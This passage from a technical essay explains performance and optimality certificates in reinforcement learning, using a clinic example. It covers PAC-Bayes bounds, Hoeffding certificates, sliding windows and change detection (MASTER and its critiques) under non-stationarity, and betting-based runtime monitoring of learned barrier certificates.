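In the clinic with three age groups, models can agree on a wrong answer even without a neural network. If someone fitted 50 straight lines to 50 random resamples of the 17,000 patients, nearly all would give drug B a success rate between 53% and 57% for old patients, but the true rate is 40%. The lines agree because every fit assumes that the success rate changes linearly with age. Their spread measures only how much the fit depends on which patients happened to be in the data.

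A neural network could fit the curve and would avoid this error. But in states without data, its output depends on its architecture and training, which the members of an ensemble usually share. When the members disagree in those states, it is often a useful warning, but I know of no theoretical reason why the true value should lie within their spread with probability 1 − δ.

A network trained to output its own margin of error has the same weakness, because it learned the margins from states in its training data.

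Wu and colleagues' width would in principle be valid for a class of networks that contains the true function. To compute it, the agent would have to find, among all the networks that fit the data, the one that assigns an action the highest value. If the search misses that network, the interval is too narrow, and again the error goes undetected.

### What PAC-Bayes bounds certify

A more rigorous approach to networks uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover predictors picked at random from a distribution ρ. The user fixes another distribution ρ₀, the prior, before seeing the data. With N independent data points and losses between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once, that

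kl(observed loss ‖ expected loss) ≤ ( KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N,

where both losses are averages over ρ, and kl(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Because the bound holds for all ρ, the user may choose ρ with the same data. The price is the term KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀), which measures how far training has moved ρ away from the prior. For an observed loss of 0.07 on 1,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.105 if ρ hasn't moved at all, and at most 0.188 if the KL term is 50.

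A good prior therefore matters a lot. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, get one by splitting the data into portions. They learn a distribution from the early portions, use it as the prior for the next portion, and bound only the *excess* loss, which is the new loss minus a fraction κ of the previous loss. The full bound is the excess bound plus κ times the previous full bound. If κ is 0.5, the first bound is 0.20 and each excess bound is 0.03, then the second bound is 0.13 and the third is 0.095.

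They apply this to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses the actions and others estimate their value. After training, they freeze the policy and run it for a few evaluation episodes. They thin out the recorded returns so that they can treat the data as independent, then train probabilistic networks on what remains. The bound limits the expected loss of these networks. On several locomotion tasks, they report certificates tight enough to be considered for practical use. The certificates were tighter with more portions and for policies that performed better.

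*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) also aims at performance certificates for deep reinforcement learning, with robots and autonomous systems in mind.

Tasdighi and colleagues certify how a finished policy performs. Their certificates don't bound its optimality gap, because test episodes of one policy give no information about the optimal return.

### Using a known maximum score

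Sometimes the user has an upper bound on the optimal return without learning anything, because the task has a maximum score. Suppose each episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a frozen policy succeeds in 930 of 1,000 independent test episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence its true success rate is at least

0.930 − √( ln(1/0.05) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.891.

No policy can score above 1, so the gap is at most 0.109. This optimality certificate is valid for a network of any size and requires no assumptions about states, features or dynamics. Tasdighi and colleagues cite a sharper inequality, based on kl, that raises the lower bound to 0.908 and reduces the certificate to 0.092.

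The certificate applies only to that policy. If training continues, each new policy needs its own 1,000 test episodes. The test episodes also must not have influenced the choice of policy. If the user tested 100 policies and kept the one with 930 successes, each test should use only a hundredth of δ, which raises the certificate to 0.132.

The certificate also holds only for the distribution of patients it was tested on. A policy that succeeds with 97% of young patients and 57% of old ones succeeds with 93% overall if nine patients in ten are young. In a hospital where half the patients are old, it succeeds with 77%, so its success rate could be as much as 0.23 below optimal.

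The certificate is looser when the best policy falls further short of the maximum. If the best possible success rate is 0.94, the policy with a true rate of 0.93 has a gap of 0.01, but more testing cannot bring its certificate below 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. In the four-visit clinic, where no policy can score above 3, this method's certificate for the optimal policy "always B" cannot be smaller than 3 − 2.752 = 0.248.

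A lower ceiling on the optimal return tightens the certificate, provided there is independent evidence for it. If doctors know that 4% of patients respond to neither drug, no policy can succeed with more than 96%, and the certificate drops from 0.109 to 0.069. The ceiling could also come from a structured model such as ORLC-SI's, with δ divided between the test and the model. The user would then rely on the model only for the ceiling. If the model were wrong, the optimality certificate could be false, but the lower bound of the return certificate would still hold.

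## What happens to a certificate when the environment changes?

Every certificate so far relies on past episodes being informative about the next one. In a clinic that runs for years, two things can change. In a context shift, the mix of patients changes but the rule linking a patient's record to the results stays fixed. For example, a neighbouring hospital might close and send over older patients, who respond to each drug as older patients always have. In a rule change, the rewards or the dynamics change, perhaps because a manufacturer alters a drug, so two patients with identical records treated a year apart respond differently.

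### New patients under the old rule

Certificates stay valid after a context shift, because the weights that link records to results haven't changed and ORLC-SI's widths hold for any sequence of patients. The certificate gets larger for people unlike those in the data. Certificates in a tabular problem also stay valid if patients start to arrive in different states, because ORLC's intervals for all states hold at once.

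Dann and colleagues simulated such a shift with ORLC-SI on a problem with 10 states, 40 actions and a horizon of 5. Each episode came with a record of ten shares that added up to 1, and the expected rewards were linear in these shares. The transition probabilities were the same for every record. Four of the ten shares together made up less than 1% of the record on average in the first 2 million episodes and 40% in the next 2 million.

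The true gap jumped at the shift because the agent had learned little about how those four shares affect rewards. The certificate jumped with it. Over the whole run, the certificates and true gaps had a correlation of 0.94.

This is good evidence that a certificate can signal a context shift, but only when the linear model is correct, as it was here by design. Even if the old policy had been optimal for the new patients, the certificate would have jumped because their records were unlike the earlier ones.

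The same event can cause either kind of change, depending on what the agent can observe. Dann and colleagues give the example of a call centre that suddenly gets many calls because of a regional outage. If the agent can see that a caller lives in the affected region, and has handled a few outages before, this is a context shift. If nothing in the record shows the outage, callers who look the same as last week's now need different help, so the rule appears to the agent to have changed.

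### A treatment that stops working

Suppose a policy has averaged 0.70 over 400 episodes, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment then changes so that its return falls to 0.30. With the width w(n) from the two-armed bandit and δ = 0.05, its interval at the time of the change is [0.557, 0.843], which does not contain the new return from the first episode after the change.

The agent keeps averaging old and new results together. If the results match the true means, the average after m further episodes is

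0.30 + 160/n, where n = 400 + m,

and the interval excludes the truth as long as 160/n > w(n). At n = 2,550 the error is 0.06275 and the width is 0.06273. One episode later, the interval finally includes 0.30. The certificate has been false for about 2,150 episodes.

A longer record before the change delays recovery. If the policy had averaged 0.70 over 4,000 episodes instead of 400, its interval would have stayed false for about 175,000 more episodes. Recovery time grows roughly with the square of the amount of old data, so the agent with the narrowest interval before the change takes by far the longest to recover.

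A supervisor may be able to act sooner than this. If the clinic's fallback treatment is worth 0.50 and the clinician allows the policy only while the lower end of the agent's interval is at least 0.50, she will stop it after 83 more patients, after losing about 17 successes. But if the agent gets no more data after that, its interval will stay false, at about [0.50, 0.76].

The optimality certificate fails too. Let this policy be arm A, and let arm B have averaged 0.60, its true value, over another 400 episodes. After A's fall, its true value is 0.30 below B's. An optimistic agent plays A 109 more times before the upper end of A's confidence interval falls below B's. Each time, it issues a certificate between 0.26 and 0.29, which is false because the true gap is 0.30. It then switches to B, which is now the best arm, and its certificates are true again. An optimistic agent responds to such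 a fall fairly soon because it is playing the policy whose value fell.

### A treatment that starts working

An improvement in an arm the agent has stopped playing is harder to notice. Suppose arm A stays at 0.70, and arm B averaged 0.30 over 100 early trials. The upper end of B's confidence interval is 0.561. A's upper end never falls that low, so the agent has no reason to play B again and won't notice if B improves to 0.90.

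The gap of playing A jumps to 0.20, but nothing in the agent's data changes. A's certificate is false, and it keeps shrinking, from about 0.068 after 10,000 plays to 0.008 after a million. A's interval would eventually have recovered from a fall in A's value, but more data on A cannot help here, because the error is in the upper bound on the optimal return.

The older low-regret algorithms have an advantage when the environment changes, because their confidence widths grow slowly and they eventually retry every action. UBEV and ORLC avoid these extra trials by using fixed widths, which is efficient only if the action's effects haven't changed.

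### Using only recent data

The obvious remedy is a sliding window, in which the agent uses only the last W episodes. For a single policy that runs in every episode, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid width if the policy's return changes by at most v from one episode to the next:

√( ln(2T/δ) / (2W) ) + v(W + 1)/2.

The square-root term accounts for the noise in W rewards. The other term accounts for the drift, since the rewards in the window are on average (W + 1)/2 episodes old.

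T is the number of episodes for which the guarantee has to hold, and with a fixed-length window it must be finite unless the interval's width slowly grows. The noise in such a window never averages out, so if the agent ran forever, the estimate from some window would eventually be far enough off to break the bound. Intervals that use all the data avoid this because they keep gaining observations.

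With δ = 0.05 and T = 100,000, the example of the fall from 0.70 to 0.30 looks like this, ignoring the drift term:

| Data in the average | Width at the time of the fall | Further episodes with a false interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 episodes so far, and all later ones | 0.143 | 2,150 |
| Last 400 | 0.138 | 262 |
| Last 100 | 0.276 | 31 |

A shorter window recovers faster, but its interval is wide at all times, including the years in which nothing changes.

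When drift is slow, one window size W minimizes the width. If v = 0.0001, so that a return could move from 0 to 1 in 10,000 episodes, the minimum width is 0.137, at W ≈ 913. Running the agent longer does not reduce this minimum. The minimum grows with the cube root of v, so drift that is ten times as fast makes it a little over twice as large.

An agent can restart from nothing at regular intervals, or it can discount old data so that each result counts slightly less with every episode that passes. Both methods must balance having enough data to learn from against using data that is out of date. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) studies restarts for a pricing problem. The total loss is at most the loss from learning afresh in every batch, the interval between restarts, plus a term proportional to the batch length times the total drift.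 Longer batches reduce the learning loss but increase the drift term. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) studies discounting and finds that the weight on old data should shrink each episode by a fraction of about √(Δ/T), where Δ is the total amount of change over T episodes. If Δ/T is 0.0001, the weight shrinks by about 1% per episode, so the agent effectively remembers about 100 episodes.

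All these settings depend on how much the environment will change, which a clinic rarely knows. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), on software agents that operate changing websites, proves a bound for a sliding-window learner, but its best version needs an "oracle-tuned" window. These results also bound only total regret, so even with the right settings they don't give a bound for the next episode.

#### What a known limit on drift buys

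If the clinic does know v, it can keep its certificates valid for the arms it isn't playing. The agent widens B's last interval by v per episode. With v = 0.0001, B's upper end rises from 0.561 and passes A's windowed upper end of 0.837 after about 2,760 episodes. The optimistic agent then tries B again. Until it does, the certificate grows to allow for B's possible improvement, while the agent learns nothing new about B.

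Without such a limit, no method can give a valid certificate below the largest possible gap, because the rule might change just before the next patient and no past data could reveal the change. A clinic without a known limit can only try to keep the period of false certificates short.

#### Going back on a schedule

To detect that B has improved, the agent has to play B. Suppose it does so every 50th episode and records these results separately from the 100 early ones. If B improves to 0.90 just as the new record begins, the new interval lies entirely above the old one after 54 trials, which takes 2,700 episodes. During that time, patients on A lose 0.20 each. If the agent plays B every tenth episode, the delay falls to 540 episodes.

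Forced trials reduce reward the most when the environment doesn't change. As long as B is worth 0.30, each forced trial reduces expected reward by 0.40. The average loss per patient is 0.008 if the agent tries B every 50th time, and 0.04 if it tries B every tenth time. With many actions, the agent has to divide its trials among all of them.

### Treating a broken bound as evidence of change

An agent that could detect changes in its environment would need to discard old data only after a change. Wei and Luo (2021) proposed a method of this kind, MASTER, in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. It wraps around an existing learner designed for a fixed environment, and it requires no advance knowledge of how often or how much the environment changes.

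The goal is low *dynamic* regret, which compares each episode with the best policy for that episode. Wei and Luo give two measures of change. L is the number of stretches during which the environment stays the same, and Δ adds up the sizes of all the changes. According to their theorem, MASTER's dynamic regret is at most of order

min( √(LT), Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T ),

apart from logarithms and the size of the problem. The term Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) agrees with the window calculation, where the smallest width grew with the cube root of the drift per episode. Fixed windows, regular restarts and discounting achieve at best L^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even if the user knows L. For ten stretches in a million episodes, that is about 21,500, compared with 3,200 for √(LT).

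MASTER needs a learner that announces an optimistic estimate before each episode, meaning an upper bound on the optimal return. ORLC's upper bound is an example. Write f̃ for this estimate, f⋆ for the optimal return and R for the reward the agent then collects, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The loss in an episode splits into two parts:

f⋆ − R = (f⋆ − f̃) + (f̃ − R).

If nothing has changed, f⋆ − f̃ is at most 0 and the average of f̃ − R soon becomes small. MASTER checks each part with its own test:

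- **Shortfall test.** If the rewards have on average been far below the optimistic estimates, the policy has got worse. The agent can compute f̃ − R directly, so this test needs no extra exploration.
- **Improvement test.** If a learner collects much more reward than the lowest optimistic estimate so far, that estimate can no longer be an upper bound. Some policy has become better than the agent thought possible.

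After either alarm, MASTER discards everything and starts again.

The improvement test can detect an improvement only if some learner plays the improved policy. In the example, the main learner will never return to B. MASTER therefore starts additional copies of the learner at random times. A new copy has no data, so it tries both arms, finds that B now gives a reward of 0.90, and soon collects more than the main learner's upper bound of about 0.73.

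These copies run for periods of different lengths. For example, MASTER divides a block of 1,024 episodes into 16 periods of 64 episodes and starts a new copy in each with probability √(64/1,024) = 1/4. It does the same for periods whose lengths are the other powers of two up to 1,024. At any moment, the copy with the shortest period is active and the others are paused. Short periods let MASTER detect large changes quickly, but it needs longer ones to detect small changes. A copy is less likely to start in a shorter period, which limits the reward lost to relearning.

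### The tests that never went off

The proof needs these tests to give few false alarms, so their thresholds are high. The improvement test requires a copy's average reward over t episodes to exceed the upper bound by at least

54 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √t.

With T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 43.6 even for a copy that runs the whole time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the test can't trigger. The shortfall test's margin is a third as large, 14.5, which is still too large for that test to trigger.

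Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculate in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that a run must last at least 1.24 billion episodes before detection is possible. A clinic that treats one patient a minute would need almost 2,400 years to reach that number. This assumes the largest conceivable change. If the quantities in the tests can only range from 0 to 0.1, the minimum is about 313 billion episodes. With the formulas that Wei and Luo propose for two arms, it is 143 billion.

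The 1.24 billion figure comes from the margin of the improvement test. By the same calculation, the shortfall test could trigger after about 80 million episodes, which makes little practical difference.

MASTER's regret bound is also uninformative for any realistic run. With its constants and logarithms written out, it is at least

24 · (log₂ T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T),

which is larger than T until T exceeds 4 × 10¹⁴. An agent that got every episode wrong would satisfy it.

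Gerogiannis and colleagues then ran MASTER on five-armed bandits for up to 100,000 episodes, with 4,000 runs per setting. In the 100,000-episode runs, it declared no changes, even in settings that had thousands. It performed about as well as an algorithm that restarts with 5% probability in each episode. These results are consistent with Wei and Luo's theorem, which describes growth rates, but they show that a method with the best possible rate may do nothing useful at practical run lengths.

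### Detecting the change directly

The same researchers tested an alternative from a branch of statistics called quickest change detection. After every episode, the detector checks each point where the record could be split in two and compares how well two separate averages fit the results with how well one does. Suppose each reward in the example of the fall is either 0 or 1. After 50 episodes at 0.30, the record is about three million times more likely with two averages than with one. The threshold for declaring a change has to be high because the detector checks many possible splits, but 50 episodes are still far fewer than 2,150.

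The agent restarts when the detector signals a change. These methods consistently had lower regret than MASTER, but they also missed changes. In runs with ten evenly spaced changes, one of them, GLRklUCB, declared an average of 8.3 changes per run when a random number of arms moved by 0.1 to 0.4, but only 1.2 when the worst arm became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. Missing a change that small loses little reward, but it may still make a certificate false if the certificate is small.

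GLRklUCB also makes forced trials of all arms. Versions without forced trials had even lower regret in these experiments, which seems to contradict the example in which B improves unnoticed. They may have done well because their confidence widths include a logarithm that grows over time, which sends them back to every arm now and then. Having only five arms may also have helped, since a restart soon finds whichever arm has improved. ORLC's fixed widths would not send it back to neglected arms in this way.

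Later work has kept the detector, and *DAL* (2025) turned the idea into a general wrapper for bandit algorithms. Its successor, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), combines a change detector and scheduled forced exploration with any learner made for a fixed environment. Like MASTER, this combination needs no advance knowledge of the changes.

*DARLING* (2026) extends detection and restarts to MDPs and makes two further criticisms of MASTER. It calculates that in tabular MDPs, MASTER's tests need at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before they can trigger. It also claims that MASTER's regret proof contains an error, because the proof conditions on some of the random numbers that schedule the copies but then treats their distribution as unchanged. As far as its researchers know, the error can't be fixed. This is a more serious criticism than that of Gerogiannis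 and colleagues, who accepted the theorem. An independent check would be worthwhile, since the claim comes from the developers of a competing method.

Combining ORLC with a detector would weaken the original guarantee that *all* certificates hold with probability 1 − δ, because certificates can be false between a change and the alarm. If changes come every 10,000 episodes on average and each takes 50 episodes to detect, about 0.5% of certificates could be false for this reason. Even this estimate assumes that every change affects something the agent plays often.

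### Testing a certificate while it is in use

A detector checks for any change in the environment, but a loose certificate remains true after many changes. A supervisor could instead test whether the certificate still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of certificate, one that concerns safety.

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of a system such as a drone. B is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a drone that starts in a state with B = 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe. Engineers often learn B from simulated data, so the condition on its expected value may fail when the real system differs from the simulation.

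The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the certificate. It starts each episode with a stake M = 1. After every step it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ · (B(new state) − B(old state)),

where it must choose the size of the bet, λ ≥ 0, before it sees the new state. λ may be at most 1/B(old state), so that M can't become negative. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the stake by 10%, and a fall to 0.08 reduces it by 10%.

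If the certificate is right, B doesn't rise on average, so no way of betting makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of M *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. Someone can check M after every step, as with a confidence sequence, and the monitor needs no model of the system.

Cao and colleagues choose λ from the recent increases in B, and bet nothing when B has recently been falling. They compare this adaptive bet with the simplest one, λ = 1/B(old state), which amounts to waiting until B is 20 times its starting value. They simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, at α = 0.05.

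| | Adaptive bet | Simple bet |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate: highest false-alarm rate for any starting state | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Disturbance added from step 100: starting states with an alarm rate above 5% | 82% | 18% |
| Certificate invalid from the beginning: starting states with an alarm rate above 5% | 79% | 24% |

Both methods kept their false alarm rate below the promised 5%, and neither gave any false alarms on a further system with a valid certificate. The adaptive bet detected invalid certificates from far more starting states than the simple bet did. In the disturbed system, however, the simple bet's highest alarm rate from any starting state was 100%, compared with 92% for the adaptive bet.

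The user can also vary the threshold over the episode. A higher threshold early avoids alarms from brief fluctuations and keeps the 5% guarantee. A lower one gives earlier warnings, but it raised the limit on false alarms to 13.6% in the version Cao and colleagues tested.

An alarm means that the certificate is wrong, but the system may still be safe. In the disturbed system, 47% of the runs raised an alarm with the higher early threshold, and none became unsafe. A system can also become unsafe before the monitor raises an alarm. In tests on a simulated or physical robot arm with deliberately introduced faults, the arm left the permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs, compared with 19 when it stopped at the alarm. Some of these exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Stopping did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in under 7% of the faulty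 runs with or without stopping.

The false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately. Cao and colleagues point out that a user can instead divide α among the episodes, which raises the thresholds and slows detection.

### What carries over to the optimality gap

The same kind of bet works on the lower end of a return certificate. Write lₖ for the lower end that the agent announces before episode k, and Xₖ for the reward it then collects, between 0 and 1. After each episode the monitor multiplies its stake by

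1 + λ · (lₖ − Xₖ).

If every lower bound holds, the expected reward in episode k is at least lₖ, so the bet makes no profit on average. The policy can change between episodes because each episode has its own lₖ. The monitor can also carry its stake from one episode to the next, so α limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

When the policy's return falls from 0.70 to 0.30, the interval's lower end is 0.557. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and λ = 1. A stake of 1 placed at the time of the change typically grows to 20 after about 24 episodes. The clinic can then discard the old data instead of waiting 2,150 episodes for the interval to become correct again.

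The optimality certificate also needs an upper bound on the optimal return, which the method can only partly check. Cao and colleagues' monitor can compute the function B for every state it observes, but nobody observes the optimal return, so it cannot be compared with its upper bound directly. A supervisor can only bet that some action will do better than the upper end of that action's interval. If the agent plays action B after that action improves to 0.90, a bet against the old upper end of 0.561 typically wins after about 12 trials, whereas comparing intervals took 54. While the agent plays only action A, the rewards stay around 0.70, which is consistent with the certificates, so the monitor cannot detect the improvement by betting.

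Rewards can show that an upper bound on the optimal return is too low, as in MASTER's improvement test, but a long period without alarms doesn't confirm that the bound holds. Evidence for that has to come from exploration that seems unnecessary given the certificates.

In an MDP, the agent can keep testing each state-action pair instead of replaying every policy it has abandoned, because the pairs' rewards and transition probabilities determine the return of every policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means testing 40 pairs. But *DARLING* notes that the agent can detect a change only in states it still visits. If one patient in 10,000 develops a certain complication, testing a treatment for it 12 times takes about 120,000 patients, even if doctors give that treatment every time.
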